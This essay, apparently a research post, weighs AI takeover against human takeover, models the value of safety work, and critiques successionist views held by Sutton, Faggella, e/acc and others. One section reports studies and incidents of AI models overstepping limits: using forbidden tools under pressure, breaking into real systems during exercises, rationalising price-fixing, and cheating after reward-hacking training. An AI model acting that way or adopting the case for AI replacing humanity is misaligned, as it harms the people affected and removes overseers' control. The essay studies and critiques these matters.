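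Other readers agreed that people could recover more easily from a human takeover than from an AI takeover, because a dictator can die or change his mind. Someone objected that he would ask his AI how to cement his power, and might even become immortal. The reply was that he would still be easier to influence or outlive than a superintelligence. This is probably the best reason for preferring a human dictator, because it holds even if he is no nicer than the AI. But it gets weaker as AI gets better at protecting him.

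### Whether good behaviour survives pressure

Davidson starts from how kind current models are, so it matters whether they stay kind when that means giving something up. Researchers ran relevant tests in 2025 and 2026. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) distinguishes between threats from a user and pressure that arises from the task itself, when an agent can't easily finish it while following its safety rules.

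In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) created thousands of tasks that put models under workplace pressure. They gave the model two tools and told it that either would complete the task. One was safe, and the instructions warned the model against using the other and described the harm it would do. The researchers rigged the safe tool to always fail and told the model that the failure wasn't its fault. They then sent up to twelve increasingly urgent messages from increasingly senior people about such things as deadlines, money or the model's own survival.

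Without pressure, most models behaved well. OpenAI's o3, for example, used the harmful tool in about 2% of cases. By the end of the pressure messages, models had used it in 46.9% of cases on average, ranging from 10.5% for o3 to 79.0% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models could tell that the tool was forbidden, because they answered correctly more than 99% of the time when the researchers asked whether they were allowed to use it. Some models also seem to have responded more to the tool's name than to its consequences. When the researchers gave the harmful tool an innocent name but left the warnings in place, the rate for OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3%.

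A model in this test could finish its task only by misbehaving, and it had many opportunities to give in, so 46.9% is not an estimate of how often models misbehave in ordinary work. The benchmark also tests only models, so it doesn't show that humans behave better. Sehwag and colleagues took the idea from research on humans, who generally avoid doing harm until they face acute stress or strong incentives. People given a broken safe tool and a furious board might have done no better. The results are still a good reason not to assume that a polite model is a good one.

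Petrova and Burden (2026) report more encouraging results for Davidson in *Pressure Reveals Character*. They tested 24 models in 904 scenarios covering 37 kinds of behaviour, including honesty under social pressure and willingness to accept correction. Models that did well on one usually did well on the others, and a single factor accounted for 60.2% of the variation. This would fit with training giving a model a generally good character, but companies that train carefully for honesty may also train carefully for everything else. Self-preservation was the one behaviour that didn't fit the pattern, which is a problem for Davidson because avoiding shutdown is one of the standard reasons why an AI might seize power. The best model passed 90% of the scenarios and the worst 43%, so how kind "today's AI" is depends on the model.

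The most realistic evidence came from four incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into real organizations' systems during security exercises. Anthropic published an assessment of the incidents in September 2026. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to it. One model, Claude Mythos 5, kept explaining away evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic's tests before release hadn't revealed misalignment this severe, though the company had seen milder versions. In a business test, for example, a related model talked itself into price-fixing after earlier calling the practice unethical.

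Anthropic then recreated the situation in a simulation. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, and two newer models did so in about a third. These rates are probably too high, since the software running the test was designed to provoke bad behaviour. The models also acted harmfully only when they had reasoned that the situation was fake in some way, which was true of the simulation. In the original incidents, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise and no attempts to conceal anything. The models behaved less like AIs secretly seeking power than like the overzealous employees Davidson worries about, who care too much about finishing the task.

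Training seems to make a large difference. Anthropic deliberately trained one model in environments that encouraged it to cheat on its tasks. In a simplified simulation of another cyberattack, this model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight of the company's ordinary models never did. Davidson can take this as a sign that people who control training have a lot of control over behaviour, and Evhub can take it as a sign of what happens when they reward the wrong things. Both interpretations are reasonable, but the result doesn't show how often developers will reward the wrong things by accident.

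None of these tests gave a model a real chance to rule the world. Anthropic says designing tests that predict how a model will behave in actual use is an open research problem. A takeover would differ from the tests much more than ordinary use does. The evidence from current models supports some confidence that developers can improve behaviour, but very little about what an AI would do with unlimited power.

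### The skater nobody has watched

Even if humans are as bad as their critics think, AI wouldn't necessarily be better. Economists call the mistake of assuming that it would the "nirvana approach." In the 1960s Kenneth Arrow argued that private companies would invest too little in inventions, so the government or some other body that didn't depend on profit should finance research. Demsetz (1969), in *Information and Efficiency*, objected that nobody could establish this by examining private companies alone, since government officials dislike risk too and might do a worse job. Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) compares the mistake to a skating judge who watches only the first skater and then gives the prize to the second.

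Demsetz called this the nirvana approach, and most economists now call it the nirvana fallacy. He thought people who compare real institutions with an ideal tend to make three errors, and all three appear in arguments about AI. They assume the grass is greener elsewhere, as when someone lists human wars and concludes that machines would keep the peace. They expect a free lunch, as when someone praises rule by a wise AI but leaves out how hard it would be to build one and the risk of getting it wrong. And they imagine people could be different, as when someone blames a human institution for problems that would disappear if everyone were perfectly good.

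Demsetz accepted that people could measure every realistic option against the same ideal and choose the one that came closest. For example, a person who counts factory farming against humanity should also ask how the AI most likely to be in charge would treat animals. If she doesn't know, her disgust at factory farms is a reason to change how humans treat animals, but not yet a reason to prefer AI.

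A related mistake, which Jan Kulveit has also described, is to infer from "some successor could be good" that "the likely successor is good". Christiano's simulated planet may show that some unaligned AI would deserve the universe. But if ten out of a thousand ways to build a superintelligence would produce a wonderful successor, we would still know very little about the one that a company in a hurry will build. The phrase "worthy successor" makes this mistake easier, because a worthy successor is good by definition, and people can agree about how good it would be without asking whether anybody is going to build it.

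This criticism doesn't apply to every doubter. Barnett and Davidson both give reasons to expect that real AI systems will pick up some human values, so they have at least tried to assess the AI side of the comparison. Their reasons may be weak, but showing that takes evidence about AI, not just an accusation of wishful thinking.

### The same mistake in reverse

People who fear AI can make the opposite mistake by comparing humanity at its best with the worst AI they can imagine. One commenter on Davidson's essay thought this was common on LessWrong, and that people there ask what it would take for the future to go really well, notice that the answer probably involves human control, and stop there. The commenter thought they should compare the average world in which humans control advanced AI with the average world in which AI is in control, and wasn't confident that even control by the US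 government would turn out well.

Another reader replied that the community had thought about this more than the commenter supposed, and that several people had concluded human takeover was probably better in expectation than AI takeover. This reader thought Davidson's arguments, though not his conclusion, pointed the same way.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that we should expect a very bad AI. According to the summary in Carlsmith (2025), *Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety*, they think current methods will give AI a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn rewards in training, and that a superintelligence with such drives would take over and create a world that humans would find basically worthless. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to natural selection, which favoured animals that passed on their genes but produced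 humans who want other things and use contraception.

Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, isn't convinced the comparison holds. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so they couldn't have wanted it. An AI trained on human writing has concepts of good and bad available from the beginning, and could come to care about them directly. It also hasn't been very hard to turn AI systems into reasonable assistants. When an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved bizarrely, many people took it as evidence that AI minds were alien. Carlsmith thinks those people should also count the later chatbots that didn't behave that way as evidence.

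These are good reasons not to treat the paperclip maximizer as the typical AI. They don't show that an AI would care about the concepts it has learned, and the incidents at Anthropic happened or came to light only after Carlsmith gave the talk. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, the essay on which he based the talk, Carlsmith applies his worry about extreme optimization to human-like motives too. He therefore thinks developers shouldn't try to build a system that pursues long-term goals with that much power. If they can avoid building one, nobody has to choose between a human dictator and an AI dictator.

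Even comparing average worlds may be a mistake for someone deciding whether to work on alignment. As another commenter on Davidson's essay pointed out, that person's work matters most where humanity would otherwise just barely fail. So they should compare a world where people only just align AI with one where they only just fail to. In a near miss, the AI is more likely to have kept some human values, and the two worlds may be closer in value than the average worlds are. But if value is as fragile as Yudkowsky thinks, a near miss could be as bad as a complete failure.

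## If humans are no better, should we try less hard to prevent takeover?

Nobody has shown or ruled out that a future directed by AI would be as good as one directed by humans, so anyone deciding how hard to work against takeover has to guess. Someone who thinks there is a serious chance that the two would be equally good may have a reason to do less, but usually a weaker one than she might expect.

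### How much doubt takes away

If a project lowers the probability of takeover by Δp, its value is:

Δp × [(1 − r)V + L]

V is the long-run value of a future directed by humans, and r is the value of a takeover future as a fraction of V. If r = 0, the takeover future has no value; if r = 1, the two futures are equally good; and if r = 2, the AI's future is twice as good. L is the loss to people alive now, whom a takeover might kill or subdue. V excludes those people so that the formula doesn't count them twice.

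Suppose a woman is sure that a takeover would keep only a tenth of the value (r = 0.1). If V is 100 and L is 5, lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth 0.01 × (90 + 5), or 0.95. After reading Barnett, she gives parity a 30% chance and r = 0.1 a 70% chance. Her average r is now 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37, so 63% of V is still at stake. If she instead gives a 20% chance to the AI's future being twice as good and an 80% chance to r = 0.1, her average r is 0.48, and 52% of V is still at stake. L is the same in both cases, because dying in a takeover is just as bad for people alive now whatever the AI does later.

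| What she believes about a takeover future | Average r | Long-run loss | Loss including L | Value of a one-point cut in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly a tenth as good | 0.10 | 90 | 95 | 0.95 |
| 30% equally good, 70% a tenth as good | 0.37 | 63 | 68 | 0.68 |
| 20% twice as good, 80% a tenth as good | 0.48 | 52 | 57 | 0.57 |
| 95% equally good, 5% a tenth as good | 0.955 | 4.5 | 9.5 | 0.095 |
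| 50% twice as good, 50% a tenth as good | 1.05 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

Even a large drop in the value of safety work may not change what she should do. In the second row, if an hour of safety work used to do ten times as much good as her next best option, it still does about seven times as much, so she should carry on. If it used to do only 1.2 times as much, it now does less good than the alternative, and she should switch.

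### When doubt is enough

Doubt removes the case for preventing takeover if she is nearly certain of parity and also gives little weight to people alive now. With a 95% chance of parity, the long-run loss falls to 4.5, and if L is close to zero, the total loss is little more than that. The far future could be so enormous that 4.5% of its value might still be a lot, but other ways of improving it would have equally enormous benefits, and she would probably do better to work on those.

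She could also reach this conclusion if she thought an AI might do much better than humans. A 50% chance that its future would be twice as good is enough to cancel L in the table, and a 10% chance that it would be ten times as good is more than enough. But a conclusion that depends on a small chance of a wonderful AI deserves suspicion. Takeover is also irreversible, whereas humans who keep control could still build such an AI later. V therefore already includes some of the value she is crediting to takeover.

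She has less reason to relax about takeover if she merely thinks badly of humans than if she thinks very well of AI. In the third row, the human future is worth 100 and there is a 20% chance that the AI's would be worth 200. Suppose she instead fears a 20% chance that the human future would be worth only 10, which an AI would improve to 20. Then r is still 2, but preventing the takeover gives up a gain of only 10 instead of 100. If the other 80% stays the same, the average long-run loss is 70 instead of 52.

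In his *Quick takes*, Barnett says that he views unaligned AIs as having comparable moral value to humans. Partly because of this, he hesitates to push for more regulation. Another reason is that he expects society to regulate AI too heavily whatever he does.

### The people who are here already

L alone could justify a lot of work. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley ask how much the US government should spend if future generations don't matter at all. They use the government's method for road safety, in which the Department of Transportation values a measure that saves one life on average at about $11.8 million, with a range that starts at $7 million.

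Shulman and Thornley consider a ten-year package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion. They assume it would lower the chance of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people by a tenth of a percentage point. On average this would save about 181,500 American lives, worth $1.27 trillion at the lowest valuation. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces the benefit to $646 billion, of which about $517 billion would go to Americans already alive. So the package is worth buying even if V is zero. They think it would actually lower the risk by about half a percentage point, and with less cautious assumptions throughout, the benefits are more than twenty times the costs.

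Most of the money would go on pandemics, and AI safety and governance would get at most $10 billion. On the most cautious figures, and counting only Americans now alive, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by about one in 50,000. That is a small reduction, though nobody can measure whether a research programme has achieved it. The calculation assumes a catastrophe that kills most people. L would be smaller if an AI took over and left everyone alive, but it wouldn't be zero, because people care about having a say in how they live.

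Many people who want to prevent takeover have never thought about the value of distant galaxies. They want to stay alive, and they want their children to grow up. An essay about the flaws in human values gives them little reason to change their minds. Doubt about human values could do more to weaken the motivation of people who work on AI safety for the sake of the far future.

But slowing AI down isn't always in the interests of people now alive. Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only existing people, who have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would raise that average to about 1,400 years. If the only choice were to launch it now or never, launching would increase life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was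 below about 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years gives an average of 42 years, slightly more than 40.

Bostrom also considers waiting until AI is safer. On his figures, about one person in 40 dies each year, so a year's delay is worthwhile only if it cuts a 20% risk to about 18%. In most of his examples, the best delay is a few years at most. He often favours developing the system quickly, then pausing before its full release while researchers test it. The best delay is longer if people discount the future or are reluctant to gamble with the years they already have. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's position accelerationism and says he finds it abhorrent in present circumstances.

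Bostrom's assumptions make safety research more valuable, whoever is right about timing. If a successful launch would give each person 1,400 years of life, each person loses 35 times as much life in a failed launch as they would if they had only 40 years left. Research that lowers the risk without delaying the launch is then worth far more to people alive now.

### Making better use of the future

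Someone who thinks poorly of human values might try to improve what humans do with the future. The philosopher William MacAskill recommends much more work of this kind in *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays for the research organisation Forethought. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), which he wrote with Phil Trammell, presents a model that multiplies two numbers, Surviving and Flourishing. Surviving is the chance of avoiding a future with almost no value this century, whether the cause would be extinction or a takeover by worthless AI. Flourishing is the average value of the future if humanity does avoid that, as a percentage of the best future people could realistically achieve.

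In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill uses an 80% chance of surviving and a flourishing level of 10%, meaning that a future in which we survive has 10% of the value of the best one. Both figures are close to his own estimates. Eliminating the risk of not surviving would add a 20% chance of a future worth 10%, a gain of 2% of the value of the best future. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 90 percentage points of value with 80% probability, a gain of 72%, which is 36 times as much. Nobody could do either, but on these numbers raising flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would be worth as much as eliminating the risk.

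A future worth 10% could still be pleasant. MacAskill points out that medieval peasants would probably have seen today's rich countries as a paradise, yet those countries are far from perfect. The utopias people imagine today might fall just as far short of what is possible.

This is a serious doubt about what humans will do, but MacAskill doesn't conclude that people should care less about losing control. His doubt does make it easier for an AI to do as well as humans, since it would need to achieve only 10% of what is possible to match a human future worth 10%. But a human future that wastes most of the universe's potential can still be much better than an AI future that wastes all of it.

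Which problem to work on depends on more than its size. MacAskill and Trammell guess that the problem of poor futures is about 100 times as large as the problem of not surviving. They also think it is 10 to 100 times more neglected but 10 to 100 times harder to make progress on, so those two factors roughly cancel out. Taken literally, these guesses would make flourishing about 100 times as high a priority as survival. Yet MacAskill and Trammell conclude only that it deserves at least comparable priority, and MacAskill says that if the argument is wrong, it is probably wrong about whether anyone can make progress.

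David Manheim had made that objection a few months earlier in *...but is increasing the value of futures tractable?* (2025). He argued that people know roughly what might cause extinction and have some idea how to prevent it, but that nobody knows whether a project to improve the next thousand years is more likely to help or do harm. Some commenters replied that advanced AI could keep pursuing the same goals indefinitely, so people who influence those goals now could have a lasting effect. Manheim answered that this was a reason to work on alignment. He has a point, so a doubter who changes her priorities may end up doing much the same research.

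Readers raised other problems when MacAskill announced the series in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025). Ben West said it was hard to find projects that would reliably help. For example, giving rights to digital minds might protect them from abuse, but it could also end human control if they greatly outnumbered humans. Seth Herd thought people who put the chance of survival above 90% were far too optimistic. MacAskill's comparison doesn't depend on such a high chance of survival, because with flourishing at 10%, poor futures remain the larger problem until the risk of not surviving reaches 90%. But the gap narrows as the risk rises, and at a 50% risk poor futures are nine times as large a problem instead of 36 times.

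MacAskill and Trammell also argue that a world in which someone has to prevent a catastrophe is probably badly run in other ways. Suppose two kinds of world are equally likely. A well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and achieves 19% of the possible value if it survives, while a badly run one has a 38% risk and achieves 1%. A person who prevents a catastrophe has probably saved the badly run kind, so the future she has saved achieves only 1.9% of the possible value on average, compared with an average of 10% across both kinds. One reader objected that competition makes AI dangerous but has also produced much of human progress, so a world in danger might still turn out well. MacAskill agreed about the past but wasn't sure that competition would be as useful after advanced AI arrives.

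*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* identifies a gap that matters more to a doubter. MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse model the value of the future as a product of factors between zero and one, so no future in their model can be worse than nothing. Someone who expects human civilisation to create more misery than happiness can't use the model to decide whether survival is good. Because a fraction of a negative value makes little sense, she would also have to abandon r and compare the two futures directly.

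MacAskill and Trammell recommend thinking about which values to give AI, partly so that a superintelligence would still create a good future if it escaped human control. This would raise r. If the chance of takeover is 20% and V is 100, raising r from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.2 × 0.1 × 100 = 2 in expected value, about the same as lowering the chance of takeover by two percentage points. But raising r would not help the people killed in a takeover.

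MacAskill also wants more people to work on preventing humans from using AI to seize power. He and Trammell say that very few people are trying to prevent military coups that use AI, even though many worry about autocracy in general. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, he includes human coups among the many problems he thinks deserve a larger share of people and money.

For someone who distrusts humans, the most natural change of priorities is probably to shift from preventing AI takeover to preventing human takeover. If she agrees with Davidson that a human takeover might be worse, she has even more reason to do this. She should still ask how likely each is and how much difference her work would make. The two aims can also conflict. Putting all advanced AI in one heavily guarded project might make it easier to control, but would also let a dictator gain all of it by capturing that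 project. If she considers all this and moves her ten hours a week from AI takeover to coups, she isn't being complacent.

### Whether a good outcome could excuse it

Some people will object that expected value is the wrong way to think about this. If an AI killed people or ruled them without their consent, it would wrong them even if it went on to build a splendid civilisation, just as a thief who gives your savings to a better cause still wrongs you.

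Including L in the formula doesn't fully answer them, because if r is above 1 and V is large enough, the gain outweighs L and the formula favours letting the takeover happen. A commenter on MacAskill's announcement quoted a conversation in which the economist Tyler Cowen described a similar case, which he attributed to the philosopher Bernard Williams. Aliens are coming to Earth, and they may do away with humans but be happier here than humans could be. Cowen told Peter Singer, probably the best-known living utilitarian, that he didn't know any utilitarians who would fight on the aliens' side. Singer replied that Cowen had just met one.

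Another commenter, David Mathers, found this chilling and said Singer was supporting genocide, at least in theory. The first commenter defended Singer by saying he would only be choosing sides in a war he hadn't started. Mathers answered that someone who joined a war of extermination against Native Americans in 1800 could hardly excuse himself by saying it had already begun. That seems right. But the first commenter also said he himself would need to be very confident of the benefits before supporting an apparent atrocity, and that in practice he could almost never be that confident. So even a utilitarian who agrees with Singer about the aliens could oppose every AI takeover that anyone is likely to face.

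MacAskill says that special obligations to people alive today generally favour work on survival. He also leaves open whether a great future has to come about through a just or legitimate process. Someone who thinks it does could accept all his numbers and still not welcome a takeover.

The objection is strongest against people who would help an AI take over, or who would build one knowing that it might. Even if an AI isn't a moral agent and so can't wrong anybody, its developers are moral agents, and most of the people they are putting at risk haven't agreed to the risk.

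It is less clear how much the objection requires of everyone else. Most people believe they must not commit murder, but not that they must spend their lives preventing murders. A campaigner can't use the importance of consent to decide how to divide her week between AI safety and malaria. But she does have a reason to prevent takeover that doesn't depend on how good the AI's future would be. She has the same reason to stop a general who plans to rule the world with obedient machines, even if she likes his values.

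## Who thinks AI should replace humanity, and what do they claim?

Singer was answering a question about imaginary aliens, but successionists say something similar about the AI that companies are trying to build. They disagree among themselves about what would happen to humans, whether humans would have to consent, and what the AI would have to be like. If doubt about human values leads people to this view, their arguments should depend on that doubt, but several of the arguments hardly do.

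### Children who outgrow their parents

The roboticist Hans Moravec set out an early version of the view that AI should replace humanity in *Mind Children* (1988). He called intelligent machines our children because people would build them and they would inherit human culture. He expected humans to live off the machines' work for a time, then fade away like elderly parents while the machines spread into space. Moravec thought very little would be lost, since the machines could remember almost everything about us. He also imagined a robot surgeon that would gradually copy a patient's mind into a computer, so that some people could join the machines.

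Someone could accept all of these claims and still think people are wise and kind, as long as she expected the machines to carry on what is good about us. The comparison with children makes this seem natural, because children usually take after their parents. But Christiano's automated PepsiCo would also be a product of human culture, and it might not carry on what is good about us.

In 2015, according to Sigal Samuel's article for Vox, the Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of speciesism, which means giving a being's interests more or less weight because of its species. Page thought people should let digital minds take over, and Musk disagreed. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) attributes to Page the view that AIs are humanity's rightful heirs and the next step of cosmic evolution. Most of what the public knows about his position comes from other people, including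 Musk and the physicist Max Tegmark, who described the argument in a book. As they tell it, Page thought it unfair to hold a mind back because it runs on silicon, and he wasn't complaining about how humans behave.

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on training machines by reward, has defended succession at length. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons why it is inevitable:

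1. No government or organization speaks for all of humanity, and people don't agree about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level, so they will build superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that power will pass to AI, or to humans augmented by AI. The first and last of his four steps are the weakest. The first is that the world has no unified view of how it should be run, but countries with no common government still agreed to phase out ozone-destroying chemicals. The last is that the most intelligent beings gain power over time. The cleverest people rarely run the world, although this step is more plausible between species than within one.

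Succession might be terrible even if it is inevitable, and Sutton accepts that some versions would be bad. He gives separate reasons for welcoming it. He asks people to take the point of view of the universe, in which dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now producing designed minds. He thinks people should be proud of this and can choose to see AIs as their offspring. Patel replied that kinship alone is little reason to hand over power, since Nazis were human and nobody would want to put a future generation of them in charge.

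Sutton told Patel that people who think the current situation is good will be suspicious of change, whereas he thinks it is "pretty bad" and that humanity's track record is far from perfect. Patel answered that a Russian who disliked the tsar still had reason to ask what kind of revolution was coming. That is a good reply, because Sutton's low opinion of the present makes him more open to change without showing whether this change would be an improvement.

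Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton, at a Toronto conference in 2023, called it arrogant to presume that human goals are the best ones. He suggested treating some advanced AIs more like citizens than tools, but made an exception for self-driving cars. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who shared the stage, thought people worried too much about smarter beings exterminating less smart ones, because he said history contains virtually no examples. A possible counterexample is the moa, large birds that people hunted to extinction in New Zealand.

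Sutton also told Patel that change should be voluntary, which is hard to reconcile with his other statements. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (2023) quotes a talk in Shanghai in which he said people should embrace succession rather than resist it, and calls him a collaborationist. He has also acknowledged that AIs "could displace us from existence". And if nobody speaks for humanity, nobody can consent on its behalf. Perhaps he means only that no one should be forced to merge with a machine, but anyone who refused would still have to live in a world run by machines.

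Sutton seems to expect that world to be fairly peaceful. In the abstract for another talk, *The future of AI*, he compares the politics of AI with the politics of people and recommends decentralized cooperation in both, instead of central control based on fear. At a Shanghai conference in September 2025, he said that organizations and people who benefit from fear of AI were stoking it, according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025).

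### A successor with conditions

Dan Faggella, the market researcher who organized the New York symposium on a "worthy successor", is more selective about which AI should replace humanity. He defines a worthy successor as an AI so capable and so morally valuable that people would gladly let it decide the future of life. His two most important conditions are that it must be conscious, because otherwise nobody would be there to experience what it achieved, and that it must keep developing new powers and new kinds of value. He calls the whole range of such powers "potentia".

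These conditions make Faggella's view much less permissive than Sutton's. Chin and colleagues note that he explicitly opposes human torment and destruction, though his position still allows a digital species to replace humanity. Somebody who shares his view should be alarmed by companies racing to build whatever they can, since nobody knows how to test whether an AI is conscious. An AI that maximized some measure of potentia, his other condition, might resemble the machine that was asked for long essays and returned gibberish.

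In New York, Faggella described consciousness as a flame, perhaps the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and humanity as the torch that carries it. He asked whether we are the best carrier, and mocked the idea of tying all moral hopes forever to 23 chromosomes. His rhetoric relies on doubt about how much humans can feel and achieve, rather than on how they have behaved.

Others would accept a successor only under narrower conditions. Faggella interviewed the British cosmologist Martin Rees in *Martin Rees*, an episode of his podcast whose subtitle gives Rees's condition: "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside". Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, hold that humanity has absolute intrinsic value and that we should preserve it. But if a virus or climate change were about to wipe us out anyway, they think it might be useful to plan a successor, because it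 could hand that value down.

### Building a mind as the point of human life

In *The Silicon Man*, published in Arena Magazine in March 2026, senior editor Ginevra Davis asks readers to imagine aliens visiting our part of the galaxy in 10,000 years. They find a superintelligent AI working on its own projects, and no humans. Davis argues that, in that case, creating the AI might have been the meaning of human life.

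Davis starts with the kind of purpose a finch's beak has. The beak is for cracking nuts, although nobody designed it. Carbon-based life can start from simple chemicals and evolve, but computer chips are too precise to assemble themselves in a pond, so digital minds could only exist if biological minds built them. Davis thinks this gives humans a purpose, but she admits that a purpose isn't enough to give life meaning. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined people discovering that aliens had bred them for food, and hardly anyone would accept that as the meaning of life.

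Davis therefore also requires a meaning of life to be cosmic in scale, personal to ordinary people, and good. She thinks superintelligence would meet the first requirement by spreading through space, and the second by learning from nearly everything people have written, including Reddit posts. She calls the third the most tenuous, but argues that if some things really matter, a much smarter mind should be able to discover them, and that if nothing matters, nothing of value was ever at stake.

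The argument has a gap because an AI could understand what matters without caring about it, as Barnett conceded about human moral ideas. Davis says Yudkowsky expects disaster because he stopped believing in any meaning of life, having declared at 17 that the interim meaning of life was to build superintelligence. But when Yudkowsky later argued that value is fragile, he assumed that human lives are worth a great deal. He denies that an AI would automatically want the things that make them valuable.

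Davis does express doubt about humans, writing that we are "not the pinnacle of anything", since some other being could be kinder, happier or more creative. That is surely true, but it is also true of any child, and nobody concludes that the child should be replaced by a better one. To conclude that something should replace us, she also has to assume that the AI people actually build will be better than us, which she calls an act of trust.

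### What the universe favours

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, claims to rest on physics. Verdon, its founder, is a physicist who posts as Based Beff Jezos. He launched it in 2022, and its early texts appeal to work by another physicist, Jeremy England. When a process gives off heat, total entropy (roughly, disorder) increases by some amount ΔS. In a simplified form, this determines how likely the process is to run backwards:

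P(backward) / P(forward) = e^(−ΔS/k)

Here k is Boltzmann's constant. If ΔS is ten times k, the process is about 22,000 times less likely to run backwards than forwards, so changes that give off a lot of heat are very hard to undo. England suggested that matter with a steady source of energy, such as sunlight, may sometimes settle into arrangements that absorb and spread that energy well. He thought this might help explain how life began.

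Verdon applies the idea to civilizations. A city captures more energy than a bacterium, and a civilization with advanced AI could capture far more than a city. He concludes that the universe favours the growth of intelligence and that people should help by building AI as fast as they can. Samuel reports that Verdon calls e/acc a "meta-religion" about having faith in this process.

The physics doesn't support a claim that strong. The equation compares a process with its own reverse, so it doesn't show whether a future in which humans control AI is more likely than one in which AI controls humans. Both would give off a lot of heat. Giving off heat doesn't require intelligence either, since a forest fire releases energy much faster than the forest did.

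The step from "the universe favours this" to "we ought to help" is even weaker. Gravity makes things fall, but that doesn't justify pushing someone off a roof. If growth is guaranteed, our help is unnecessary, and if it isn't, accelerationists have to explain why it would be good. They could answer that larger civilizations contain more happy lives. That is a serious argument, but it depends on whether AI can be happy, not on how much energy it uses.

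*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) similarly argues that natural selection doesn't work for the good of a species, and that arms races could produce AIs in perpetual conflict, some of them suffering. People who want a magnificent successor therefore have a reason not to rush to build one.

Doubt about human values plays almost no part in the thermodynamic argument. Verdon could think people are entirely good and still reach the same conclusion. Whether he is a successionist depends on the definition. He would accept machines in charge if they did more for growth, but he doesn't require humans to disappear. Yet if growth is the only standard, any AI that spreads far enough is a worthy successor, including one that Faggella would consider a catastrophe. Many people who use the label are more like Tom and expect humans to benefit.

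| Advocate | What happens to humans | Who decides | What the successor must be like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | They fade away, though some may copy their minds | Competition between companies and countries | An heir to human culture |
| Sutton | They lose power and might disappear | Nobody, though he wants change to be voluntary | More intelligent |
| Faggella | They lose control and might die out, but without torment | He expects it to become a central political question | Conscious and always developing |
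| Davis | In her example, they are gone | Left open | Able to discover what matters |
| Verdon | He is indifferent | Markets and physics | Good at capturing energy and growing |

### Musk's bootloader

In August 2014 Musk wrote on Twitter, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", and added that this was increasingly probable. A bootloader is the small program that runs when a computer starts up and loads the main one. In April 2025 he wrote that humanity increasingly appeared to be a bootloader in this sense. On October 5, 2026, after another user recalled his early posts about superintelligence, he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

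*Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) collects some reactions to Musk's post. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called it terrifying and said the world's richest man was ready to replace humans with machines. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller thought Musk had finally made his endgame clear. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, read it as claiming that we are building a successor species, and challenged other technologists to say whether Musk was right.

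Musk's post can be read in other ways. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) presented it as a new version of an old warning from a man who still talks about the dangers of AI. Musk may also have been imagining humans who travel with the superintelligence or become part of it. He has said for years that humans should go to the stars themselves. Rogelberg's *Elon Musk makes the case for why his $2.2 trillion tech empire* (2026) reports that in January 2026 he defended his companies as a way to save what may be the only intelligent life in the universe. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Wants to Turn AI Into a Cosmic Religion* quotes his prediction that a far-sighted AI would care about raising the birth rate and extending humanity to the stars. Axios' *Elon Musk* reports an interview in which he said people must merge with machines to overcome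 the threat from AI.

The post doesn't say what happens to humans, so it doesn't show that Musk wants them gone. As Davis points out, a computer doesn't necessarily delete its bootloader. But Musk's attitude seems to have changed. In 2014 he hoped humanity would be more than a bootloader, and in 2026 he described how a bootloader could succeed. If his attitude has changed, doubt about human values is an unlikely reason, since he doesn't criticize them in any of the three posts. Davis thinks that when Musk wrote the 2025 post, he had spent a decade looking for a way to keep humans in charge and had given up. If Davis is right, that post is closer to the resignation of Teslo's AI employee than to successionism.

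### Replaced by machines or by ourselves

Torres objects to the label "AI successionism" because it leaves out people who hope to become posthuman by merging with machines. A person who did this might change so much that she no longer counted as human. Torres's examples include Sam Altman, who signed up with a company that hopes to digitize his brain after he dies, and Dario Amodei, who has written that digital human minds might one day help humanity transcend its physical limits. Neither appears to want AI to replace us.

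Torres distinguishes a coexistence view, on which ordinary humans live alongside posthumans, from a replacement view, on which they don't. Torres thinks coexistence is implausible because ordinary humans would be useless to the posthumans and would use up resources, so the posthumans would have no reason to keep them. Like the standard argument about misaligned AI, this assumes that the powerful wouldn't care about the weak, which is uncertain. Posthumans who began as humans, with human parents and friends, might care a good deal.

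Torres is right that a debate about successionism can miss another way for humanity to end. But Torres also calls people pro-extinctionist for wanting something that Torres predicts would lead to extinction, even if they don't want extinction itself. A fairer question for supporters of human enhancement is how they would protect people who refuse it.

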